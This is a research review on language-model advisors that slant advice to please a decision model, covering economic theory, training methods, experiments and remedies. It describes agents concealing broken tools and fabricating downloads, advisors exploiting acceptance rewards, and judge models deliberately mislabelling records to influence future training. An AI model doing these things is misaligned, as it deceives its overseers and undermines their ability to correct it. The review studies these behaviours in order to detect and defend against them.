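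t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

The right-hand side equals 0.25 + t/2, so t/2 = 0.15 and t = 0.3. The decision-maker chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the state is 0.3, the advisor wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from both actions. The advisor prefers the action that follows "low" when the state is below 0.3 and the action that follows "high" when it is above 0.3, so the decision-maker can believe either message.

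The advisor can't credibly divide the range any further. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models' honesty in this setting, gives the general rule that each interval must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if x is zero. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates the result that no information gets through when the bias is 0.25 or more. Even with a smaller bias, the decision-maker may ignore the advisor, because an outcome in which the message carries no information is always possible, as *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) notes.

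The vagueness hurts both sides. With the boundary at 0.3, the decision-maker's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero with full honesty. The advisor's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the advisor could commit to telling the truth. The decision-maker would also do better by letting the advisor choose the action. The advisor would always choose 0.1 too high, so the decision-maker's average squared error would be only 0.010. A decision model that keeps final authority over a slightly biased expert may therefore lose more from vague advice than it gains by deciding for itself.

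### Which assumptions fit language models

Some features of the model carry over easily to AI advisors. An advisor model's text costs almost nothing to produce, and the advisor can write anything. It often has information the decision model lacks, such as the pages an Anthropic subagent read during a search. Its training may also have given it a different goal, such as a preference for long or reassuring answers.

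Other assumptions of the formal model fit language models badly. Its decision-maker knows exactly how biased the advisor is and allows for it, but a language model rarely has that information. In the experiments by Ko and colleagues, misleading peers changed the decision model's answers substantially, which would not have happened if it had discounted their advice correctly. An advisor model also may not work out which message would serve it best, and may slant its advice out of habit even when it gains nothing by doing so.

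The theory also assumes that lying carries no penalty. A model trained to be honest behaves more as if there were one, a case that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds to the Crawford and Sobel setting. Such a model may reveal more than its incentives would justify. *Truthful AI Advisors* uses the theory as a benchmark for this, because an advisor that conveys many more distinct ranges than the formula allows is more open than a purely strategic one could be. An advisor that conveys fewer isn't necessarily dishonest, since the theory also allows vaguer outcomes.

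If the decision model can open the advisor's sources, as in RI-Bench, the main danger is that an advisor leaves something out. The right starting point is then an older branch of the theory, which assumes that advisors can withhold information but can't lie about it, rather than one that assumes advice can't be verified.

Training could bring models closer to the theory if the advisor and the decision model adapted to each other over many rounds, but developers often train only one of them. Estornell and colleagues trained the decision model but not its advisors, so the advisors could not learn what it would accept.

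### Slanting advice for a particular reader

Even an advisor that wants the right decision may have a reason to misreport. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse a person who takes a weighted average of their own prior belief, an advisor's recommendation and, sometimes, a personal AI assistant's recommendation. The person doesn't consider why the advisor chose its number. The advisor foresees this and chooses a number that will bring the average to its target, which may be the truth.

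If the person's prior estimate is 40, the truth is 50 and the person weighs the advisor and the prior equally, an honest report of 50 leads to a decision of 45. To bring the decision to 50, the advisor has to recommend 60. If the person also reads an assistant's estimate of 35 and weighs all three equally, the advisor has to recommend 75. If the advisor expects the person to consult the assistant half the time, no single recommendation leads to 50 in both cases. The best compromise is about 64.6, which leads to a decision of 52.3 without the assistant and 46.5 with it.

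Unlike a yes-man, the advisor here moves away from the reader's opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this correction with 69 people who made forecasts about a city's services, and it lowered the average error compared with unadjusted advice. In a team of models, though, an advisor trained with a stubborn decision model might learn to exaggerate, and a more trusting decision model would then take the exaggerated advice at face value.

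Advisors can also adapt advice to a reader by *pandering*. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an advisor who wants the best project chosen but gives no weight to the decision-maker's option of choosing none. When that option is moderately attractive, the advisor leans towards the project that looks better once recommended, even when both the advisor and the decision-maker would prefer another.

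An advisor's recommendation can make a project look better than an alternative that is worth more on average. If a safe research plan is always worth 6 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, the risky plan is worth less on average, at 5. But an honest advisor recommends the risky plan only when it is worth more than 6, and in those cases it is worth 8 on average. A recommendation for the risky plan is therefore more convincing than one for the safe plan. This gives an advisor trying to avoid having the decision model reject every plan a reason to recommend the risky one too often.

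### Rewards for correct answers and rewards for adoption

Developers can train an advisor with either of two signals. An *outcome reward* rewards the advisor when the team's final answer is correct. An *acceptance reward* rewards it when the decision model adopts or approves its advice. Acceptance rewards are tempting because they need no answer key and the system already records acceptance. But they put the advisor in the position that Che and colleagues describe, because it gets no reward when the decision model rightly rejects every proposal.

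An advisor can increase its acceptance rate by being right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing. In the example below, the decision model initially accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice that the model adopts | All advice adopted | Errors among adopted advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Advisor becomes more accurate | 90% | 40% | 85% | 5% |
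| Mistakes become more convincing | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Both changes raise the acceptance rate, but one halves the share of adopted advice that is wrong and the other doubles it. In this example, the more harmful change also gets the larger reward. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think it was the better one.

An advisor's incentive to be accurate depends on how well the decision model can check its advice. Each extra percentage point of advisor accuracy raises acceptance by the difference between the adoption rates for correct and wrong advice, which is half a point in this example. If the decision model adopted only 5% of wrong advice, the gain would be 0.85 points. If it couldn't tell right from wrong at all, greater accuracy wouldn't raise acceptance. Training an advisor to persuade the decision model can therefore raise or lower the advisor's accuracy, depending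 on whether the decision model accepts true claims more readily than false ones.

Outcome rewards still give advisors an incentive to persuade. Suppose the advisor is right 80% of the time and the decision model alone is right 60% of the time. The team is right 70% of the time if the decision model follows the advice on a random half of the questions, and 80% if it always does. An advisor that can't tell which of its findings are wrong therefore gets more reward by making all of them convincing, including the mistakes. But outcome rewards stop encouraging persuasion once the advisor is less accurate than the model it advises.

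Outcome rewards are also noisy. They can penalize an advisor for good advice that the decision model ignored, or reward it for bad advice when the decision model reached the right answer anyway.

### Training an advisor on outcomes

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that outcome training can work. Its trained advisors, called Advisor Models, are small open models that advise a larger model, which writes the final output. The larger model stays unchanged, so the method works even when a company offers that model only as a paid service.

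For each training task, the advisor reads the input and writes several alternative pieces of advice. The program adds each one to the larger model's prompt and scores the resulting output. It then trains the advisor by comparing the scores, as Estornell and colleagues did with their leader. In one variant, the larger model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the larger model revises. In longer tasks, the advisor gives new advice every few steps.

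The larger model's answers vary even when the advice stays the same, so one score is an unreliable measure of how good the advice was. As a remedy, Asawa and colleagues describe running the larger model several times on the same advice and averaging the scores, but they found this too expensive.

The researchers tested three tasks that require specialised knowledge: calculating taxes from a person's details and the filing instructions; translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English; and repairing faults in a software library in fewer steps. They trained the advisors to advise GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash respectively. Then, without further training, they had them advise the stronger GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

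| | Taxes, correct | Translation score | Software repair, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in training, alone | 64.8% | 33.1 | 19.1 |
| With untrained advisor | 52.0% | 33.2 | 13.7 |
| With trained advisor | 76.8% | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| Stronger model, alone | 67.2% | 46.2 | 31.7 |
| Stronger model with trained advisor | 85.6% | 47.8 | 26.3 |

The untrained advisor made the tax answers much worse. In software repair, it saved steps but lowered the share of faults repaired from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training brought that share back to 61.2% and kept most of the speed gain, because a failed repair earned no reward and a successful one earned between 0.5 and 1, depending on its speed. The advisor therefore couldn't increase its reward by speeding up the work in ways that made the repair fail.

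The tax test had only 25 cases, so its large gain is uncertain. The paper's abstract also reports 24.6% fewer steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro was about 17%.

Testing an advisor with a new model gives useful evidence about slant, because an advisor that had learned only to exploit one model's quirks should be of little use to another. Some advisors did help models from other companies. The software advisor, trained with a Gemini model, cut GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps to 7.1 with about the same success rate, and the translation advisor raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 40.2 to 45.1. But Asawa and colleagues say that an advisor helps most with the model it trained with, because its advice is partly tailored to that model. The trained advisor brought no significant improvement where the larger model already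 knew the subject, as with competition mathematics.

Influence also depended on giving the advice unasked. When the larger model could choose when to consult the advisor, it rarely did.

#### Learning preferences that nobody stated

In another set of tests, the task was to write reviews for named people, each of whom preferred a length between 10 and 1,000 words. The prompts never stated these preferences. The advisor saw only a score after each review, which was 1 for the exact length and lower the further the review was from that length.

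Before training, the advisor made up user preferences. It recommended 500 to 600 words for a user called Matei, who wanted ten. After training, it recommended eight to ten words, and the average score over all users was 0.94. When its prompt didn't mention length, the advisor reached the same score but took 20 passes through the training data instead of five. With 100 users, the advisor raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.85. Listing every preference in the larger model's prompt hardly helped.

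This behaviour is desirable in an advisor that serves those users. It also shows how easily an advisor can learn to guess what someone favours. If the score came from a decision model's approval, the same training could presumably teach the advisor what that model tends to approve, although Asawa and colleagues didn't test this.

A language model acted as judge in two of the tests. GPT-5 mini decided whether each review suited the reader's level, and it judged that 99.6% did after training. GPT-4.1 mini checked whether worked solutions to mathematics problems matched a student's preferences about being asked questions and seeing several methods. The advisor scored 0.948 out of 1, and training it for the judge's approval didn't reduce accuracy, since the larger model answered mathematics problems as accurately with this advisor as without one. But the advisor could easily satisfy this judge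 without losing accuracy, because a solution can ask the student questions and still be correct. An advisor whose judge preferred a wrong answer would have to choose between approval and accuracy.

### Rewarding advice that resembles a teacher's

An outcome reward can be expensive because the larger model has to run with each piece of advice before anyone can score it. Rewarding advice for resembling what an expert would have written is cheaper. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, tried this with an advisor to a financial research agent made by Samaya AI, the company he works for. Each run of the agent takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar.

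He first trained the advisor, a model with 8 billion parameters, by imitation. The agent answered 1,819 training questions using four strategies, such as extracting figures from tables in company filings or avoiding web search. A "teacher", which combined a language model with fixed rules, used the grades to write the advice that would have helped most. The advisor then learned to write the same advice from the question alone. On the 220 public test questions, the agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria with this advisor and 52.9% without it. At its high-effort setting without the advisor, the agent met 56.0% but cost 59% more per question than with the advisor.

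Koyluoglu then tried to improve the advisor with reinforcement learning. The reward measured how closely its advice matched the teacher's, with the largest weights on the choice of strategy and the specific instructions. The agent never ran during this training.

In the first attempt, the advisor received partial credit for choosing a strategy that had done fairly well. Its average reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but it was learning to recommend table extraction for almost every question. This recommendation earned 67% of the available strategy credit without the advisor having to read the question. Using table extraction on every question did raise the agent's score on the essential criteria from 53.9% to 57.9%, but a fixed line in the agent's prompt would do the same without an advisor.

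In the second attempt, only the exact strategy earned credit, and a penalty kept the advisor close to its earlier behaviour. On the training questions, the advisor's overlap with the teacher's instructions rose from 0.51 to 0.71, and it chose the teacher's strategy 34% of the time, up from 25%. Its choice of strategy didn't improve on new questions. The agent met 58.4% of the essential criteria on the test questions, down from 59.9% before this extra training.

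Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop of 1.5 points may be due to chance. The safe conclusion is that the advisor came to resemble its teacher more closely on the training questions without improving the agent's answers. After longer training by imitation, the advisor's agreement with the teacher on held-out questions likewise rose slightly, from 0.384 to 0.393, while the agent's score on the essential criteria for those questions fell from 69.2% to 65.9%.

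The teacher never decided whether to adopt the advice, so this wasn't an acceptance reward. The teacher also had much more information than an ordinary decision model, including the grades and what had worked, but its advice still had biases that an advisor could have learned. In another set of tasks, the teacher's language model estimated how long each answer should be. It matched the length of the best answer in only 149 of 450 cases, and its estimates were usually too high. Koyluoglu replaced them with the actual lengths before training the advisor. A decision model's approval would not allow this correction, because it doesn't record which answers turned out to be right.

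## Evidence on whether advisors write to please the decision model

The economic models predict that an advisor will slant its work when agreement is rewarded, but only experiments can show whether language models do this. Agreement with the decision model proves little by itself, because the advisor may have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, learned something from the decision model's opinion, or followed an instruction to build on that opinion.

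### What would show that an advisor is pleasing

An advisor *pleases* the decision model if its advice moves towards that model's view because that model makes the final decision, rather than because the view is useful evidence. A direct test would give one advisor the same question and evidence many times, changing only what it is told about the decision model. This table shows what the results might look like, with invented numbers.

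| What the advisor reads before writing | Runs in which it recommends plan A |
|---|---|
| Nobody's opinion | 50% |
| A fellow advisor favours plan A | 58% |
| The decision model favours plan A | 70% |
| The decision model favours plan B | 32% |

The rise from 50% to 58% when the opinion is attributed to a fellow advisor could be learning or conformity to a peer, since a fellow advisor has no power over the result. Attributing the same opinion to the decision model adds another 12 points. This increase is evidence of writing to please only if the advisor has no reason to think the decision model knows more, so the prompt should say that both run on the same model and have read the same documents. The last row tests whether the advisor follows the decision model's view in either direction. A 12-point difference could still be due to chance with 100 runs per row, but chance would be a very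 unlikely explanation with 400.

The prompt also mustn't ask the advisor to support the decision model's idea, because an advisor that did so would only be following instructions. The researchers could ask the advisor for an answer that the decision model will never read. If that answer stays the same while the advice changes, the advisor probably hasn't been persuaded.

RI-Bench measures the pressure that a majority of advisors puts on a decision model, which Xie and colleagues distinguish from pressure by a superior. The decision models they tested often followed their advisors too readily, but this is little evidence of whether advisors follow decision models.

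A shift in the advice doesn't necessarily harm the team. To measure harm, researchers need questions with known answers, a stated view that is wrong in some runs, and a score for the decision model's final output.

#### Pleasing by choosing the evidence

An advisor that reports only the evidence that suits the reader can mislead without writing anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows why this is a problem even for a reader who updates beliefs correctly.

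Suppose a decision model gives plan A a 60% chance of being better than plan B. An honest advisor reports one finding, which points to the better plan 80% of the time. After reading it, the decision model's average belief in plan A is 74% if A is better and 39% if it isn't.

Now suppose the decision model first names the plan it thinks is better. It names A 60% of the time, matching its 60% belief that A is better. The advisor then picks a finding as though the named plan were better. If the decision model doesn't notice this, its belief in A averages 74% after it names A and 39% after it names B. Over many runs, its belief in A still averages 60%, whichever plan is better. The advice makes the decision model more confident in whichever plan it named without bringing it closer to the truth.

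No published experiment seems to fully test whether an advisor model writes to please the model it advises, though the literature is new and one may have gone unnoticed. The closest studies each include part of such a test.

### A superior's opinion without new evidence

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) varied who disagreed with a model while keeping the evidence the same. The model plays a senior associate at an audit firm and estimates how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the company has recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million.

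After the model gives its estimate, a challenger tells it that the figure is too high or too low. The challenger is the partner in charge of the audit, another senior associate, a reviewer from a different firm or the client's chief financial officer. In some runs, the partner also hints at a career benefit, or the financial officer hints at a job.

Wang tested twelve model settings from four model families. Challenges from the partner, the fellow associate and the outside reviewer changed the estimates, but in most settings the client's challenge did not. The career hints made the models revise less, and the models described these hints as a threat to their independence.

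These results don't fit a simple desire to please whoever has power, because the outside reviewer influenced the estimates despite having no authority over the associate. Wang had expected the models to resist this reviewer, based on Herbert Simon's theory that subordinates accept some instructions from within their organisation without weighing their merits. The models may instead have deferred to anyone who seemed competent and had no stake in the result. Some models also revised only towards the more cautious figure, whereas a model revising just to agree would have moved in either direction.

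The superior in the study is a fictional person, not a decision model. The cases have no correct estimate, so Wang could measure only how far the models moved their estimates, not whether the changes did harm. Some revision may be proper, since a partner's review is a legitimate part of an audit. The challenge came after the first estimate, so the study can't show whether an advisor that already knew its superior's view would slant its first draft.

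Models may also defer less to other models than to people. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that opinions attributed to human experts swayed models more than opinions attributed to other language models. The effect appeared in factual questions, reasoning questions and moral judgements. A decision model that the prompt describes as an AI might therefore have less influence than Wang's partner did.

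### Agents that conceal their failures

An advisor can also make its work look better by leaving out what went wrong. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested this with 200 tasks and 11 models. They scored each task twice, from the agent's final report and from the full record of its actions. They called it "upward deception" when the report implied success but the record showed failure, after a term from research on employees who mislead their bosses.

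The researchers set the agents up to fail in five ways:

- The tool for reading the file was broken.
- The file didn't contain the information needed.
- The requested file was unreadable, but a readable one with a similar name lay beside it.
- The agent had to download a document without a download tool.
- The document it had to download didn't exist.

An honest agent would report the problem. GPT-5 read the agents' answers and judged whether they did.

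When the reading tool was broken, Kimi K2 answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did so least often, in 27.5%. GLM-4.5 silently used the file with the similar name in 90% of cases. Some agents wrote a document themselves and presented it as the one they had downloaded.

The superior in these tasks is a human user. Guo and colleagues never varied that user's opinions or power, so the results can't show that the agents hid failures to please someone. Training that rewards complete-looking answers could produce the same behaviour for any reader. Concealment also became more common when the agents had to follow a strict output format. An agent that may reply only with the letter of a multiple-choice option can't mention a broken tool.

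The study measured false reports but not whether they led to worse decisions. Still, a decision model that reads only its advisors' final reports is in the same position as these users. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system whose main agent also can't see how its subagents work. Subagents must cite a web address for every important conclusion so that the main agent can check it.

A controlling program could also attach a list of failed tool calls to every report, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the advisor. Guo and colleagues found that prompts against concealment reduced it only to a limited extent, so instructions alone may not be enough.

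### Reports that change with their expected use

An experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) comes closer to varying only one factor. A model acting as a judge reads a record of another model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds. The judge has to label whether the other model followed the instruction, so the correct label is always "non-compliant".

The researchers varied one sentence about how they would use the labels. In the standard version, they would use records labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed version, they would do this with records labelled compliant. A third version left the sentence out. Each model labelled 18 records five times per version.

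Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its responses in the standard version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% without the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard version to 3.3% in the reversed one. Four models from other companies had error rates between 1.1% and 14.4% in the standard version. That doesn't mean they are more reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose records involving behaviour that Claude models often consider morally important.

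The judges gave labels that went against their instructions, and they often wrote in their reasoning that an accurate label would train away good behaviour. They weren't flattering anyone, but the experiment shows that a model's report can depend on what it expects the reader to do with it. An advisor that expects the decision model to drop a plan because of one flaw might leave the flaw out, whether to please the decision model or to protect the plan.

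The labels in this experiment feed into a training process with a fixed rule, so no decision model weighs them. Lynch and colleagues measured wrong labels but didn't train a model on them, so they didn't measure any harm that training on them would cause.

### Debates in front of a judge

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, compared debates among equals with debates that a judge settles. They call an agent sycophantic if it agrees with another agent to preserve harmony at the expense of its assigned job. Two or three models answered a multiple-choice question and discussed it for five rounds. In the centralised version, a Qwen3 32B judge then read the debate and had to choose one of the debaters' answers.

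The table gives accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The single-agent figure is for the best model in each team.

| Team | Single agent | Peer discussion | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% |

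A judge helped teams of two most, adding between 3.6 and 6.5 points, compared with less than 2 for teams of three. Perhaps this is because two agents who disagree have no majority to settle the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all three two-agent teams did worse after peer discussion than a single agent, by up to 4.5 points. With a judge, they did slightly better than a single agent.

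Yao and colleagues also count how often a debate fails when the agents disagree and at least one has the right answer. For two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, the failure rate was 81.7% in peer discussion and 41.3% with a judge. These figures exaggerate the judge's benefit, because peer discussion counts as a success only if every agent ends with the right answer, while a debate with a judge succeeds whenever the judge chooses it.

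The evidence that sycophancy caused these failures is weaker than it looks, because the measures of sycophancy and failure partly overlap. GPT-5 mini rated how sycophantic each debater was, and debaters with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning, so a debater that drops a correct answer is likely to get a higher rating.

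This experiment has advisors, a judge with final authority and a measure of the final answer's accuracy. But it can't show that advisors write to please the judge, because their prompts are the same in both versions and never mention a judge. Yao and colleagues also prompted the judge to be more or less agreeable, which made little difference to accuracy. Like RI-Bench, this variation tests whether a decision model gives in to its advisors.

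### Discussions with a mistaken user

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave the agents an opinion from outside the team. A user stated an answer to a multiple-choice question, always a wrong one, and six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the user was right. The models first judged alone, then discussed the question over several rounds, and the majority's final position counted as the team's judgment.

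To measure sycophancy, the researchers also ask each model the same question without the user's opinion, then count how often the model supports the user's answer after choosing a different one on its own. This is close to comparing the first and third rows of the ideal test, but the question format also changes. The neutral question has four options, while the other is only about whether the user is correct. A better control would show the model the same claim without attributing it to anyone.

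Accuracy fell during ordinary discussion but rose when the researchers told the agents how sycophantic each of the others was. With this information, the majority's final accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher. The smallest Llama model gained the most.

Since the user is always wrong in this test, a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. Warning agents about sycophantic peers may just make them more contrary, which would raise their scores. Kasprova and colleagues report that their rankings also did better than random ones, so general contrariness is probably not the whole explanation. Tests with a user who is sometimes right would settle this.

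The study measures harm to the team's answer, but the user isn't a model and doesn't decide that answer. The models may also give a user's opinion more weight than another agent's, because developers train them to serve users.

### When agreement is not flattery

Deferring to the decision model can be reasonable if it is usually right. Suppose its first opinion is right 90% of the time, each advisor is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. When an advisor and the decision model disagree and one of them is right, it is the decision model 69% of the time. An advisor that always defers therefore raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

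If both advisors defer to the decision model, they give it no new information, and the team is right 90% of the time. If both report their own findings, and the decision model switches to their answer when they agree with each other but not with it, the team is right 92.8% of the time. The team does better even though the advisors are less accurate when they don't defer, because their mistakes are independent.

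Deference does help a team that combines advice badly, as it did when weaker advisors copied the expert before a majority vote.

Giving way to an objection can also correct a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes research that separates "progressive" changes, where the model ends up right, from "regressive" ones, where it ends up wrong. Simply telling the model it was wrong produced the most progressive changes. Objections with citations produced the highest rate of regressive changes, presumably because a citation looks like evidence even when it supports a false claim.

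Harmful and helpful revisions don't necessarily balance out. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which peers' agreement on a wrong answer added more harmful revisions than their agreement on a correct answer added helpful ones. But Wang cites research in which suppressing sycophancy also made models worse at updating on real evidence.

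#### Shared beliefs

An advisor's report may suit the decision model because both models have the same prior beliefs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers measured. The agents' analyses leaned towards what the model already believed about each subject. If the decision model runs on the same underlying model as the advisor, it probably has similar beliefs and will agree with such a report, even if the advisor knew nothing about its views. The ideal test therefore needs runs in which the advisor reads nobody's opinion.

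Models' tendency to follow others' answers may also start early in training. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared finished models with base models, which haven't had the later training that makes them helpful assistants. Both kinds of model switched from correct to incorrect answers in the same pattern under group pressure, though the later training partly reduced the effect. Human feedback that rewards flattery therefore can't be the whole cause, and some apparent flattery may be a habit of continuing in line with the preceding text.

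#### Ordinary instruction-following

Many prompts ask for behaviour that resembles flattery. Yao and colleagues told debaters to use the other agents' solutions "as additional advice". Instructions may also explain why, in research teams with a leader, collaborators' ideas converged on the leader's, and why Agachan and colleagues found extra hedging after required revisions.

A prompt's format alone can change a model's answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) criticises earlier studies of sycophancy in debates because they didn't separate the effect of the other agents' arguments from that of the prompt's structure. A suitable control would add meaningless text with the same layout as the arguments. If the advisor changed its answer as often after reading this text as after reading the arguments, neither persuasion nor an attempt to please the decision model would explain the change.

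### Remedies

None of these studies tested a remedy for advisors writing to please the decision model. Three common proposals are hiding the decision model's view, making advice anonymous and assigning an advisor to disagree.

#### Hiding the decision model's view

Some systems can already hide the decision model's view from an advisor. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's coding tool starts with a fresh context, while a "fork" inherits the main agent's full context, which could include its preferences. The handbook recommends ordinary subagents for independent judgement.

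Even with a fresh context, an advisor can learn what the decision model thinks from its instructions. In *SearchSwarm*, a subagent's only information about the project is the main agent's brief, which describes the research so far. The main agent also uses subagents to test specific hypotheses. Asking a subagent to compare the costs of plans A and B, rather than to confirm that plan A is cheaper, would avoid revealing a preference.

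Lynch and colleagues came closest to measuring how much hiding such information helps. When they removed the sentence about how the labels would be used, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell by 58 percentage points, but the model still mislabelled more than a quarter of the records. The prompt still described the judge as part of a training process, so the model could have guessed the labels' use. An advisor might similarly guess the decision model's preference from the choice of questions.

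Stricter criteria also reduced wrong labels. In the standard version, a precise definition of non-compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model gave no valid label in 75.6% of its responses, mostly because it declined to answer. With the original criteria and an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges mostly declined, but they still gave wrong labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of responses, depending on the model, and never gave the correct one. An option to decline can keep some false advice out of a team, but the decision model then has to find the answer elsewhere.

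Advisors who can't see the decision model's view may repeat work or miss the point of the request. The program could reduce these problems by collecting independent advice first, then showing the advisors the decision model's view and asking for objections.

#### Anonymous advice

Anonymity usually means the decision model doesn't know which advisor wrote each report. That can reduce favouritism, since *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that changing the displayed model names changed whose advice an orchestrator adopted. But it doesn't stop advisors from writing to please the decision model, because they still know its view.

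Anonymity helps in human organisations partly because employees fear for their reputations. An advisor model with no memory between tasks has no reputation to protect, so anonymity should help less. It also doesn't remove a training reward for having advice accepted, because the training program has to track which advisor to reward.

Hiding the decision model's identity from the advisors is a separate option. It might reduce deference even if the advisors know the decision model's view, given the evidence that models defer more to some sources than to others. Comparing the second and third rows of the ideal test would show whether it does.

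#### Assigned dissent

Yao and colleagues tested a mild form of assigned dissent. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts agreement above accuracy. They tried every combination of these prompts in two-agent debates.

Two peacemakers generally did badly, but troublemakers helped only a little. On CommonsenseQA, the best combination of personalities raised the score for two Qwen debaters from 83.6% with no assigned personalities to 83.9%, and for Qwen debating Llama from 81.0% to 82.1%. These gains may be partly luck, because the researchers tried 45 combinations for the first team and 81 for the second, and the best of so many scores tends to be high by chance.

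One paper recommends mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, although two troublemakers did best in its debates between Qwen and Llama on CommonsenseQA. These debates had no judge, so the results don't show how a decision model would use an assigned dissenter.

Telling agents to value the truth may not be enough either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried a prompt that included a payoff for correct answers, and debaters still switched from correct to incorrect answers about as often as they did without it.

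A dissenter that must object to every plan also gives the decision model little information by objecting, because it objects to good and bad plans alike. Only its reasons can be informative, so the decision model has to check them. An advisor that objects only when it finds a problem gives a clearer signal, but it may stay silent to please the decision model.

#### Testing a team for pleasing

A designer can run a small version of the ideal test on a working team. For one in every twenty requests that compare two plans, the program sends the advisor two extra copies of the request. One copy says that the decision model favours plan A, and the other says that it favours plan B. The decision model never sees the advisor's answers to these copies. The extra copies add 10% to the number of advisor calls.

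If the advisor's recommendation follows the decision model's stated preference over many requests, its advice is tailored to the decision model. Adding copies of the requests that attribute the same preferences to a fellow advisor would show how much of the shift comes from the decision model's role. Like the sycophancy rankings of Kasprova and colleagues, this test doesn't require knowing the correct answers.
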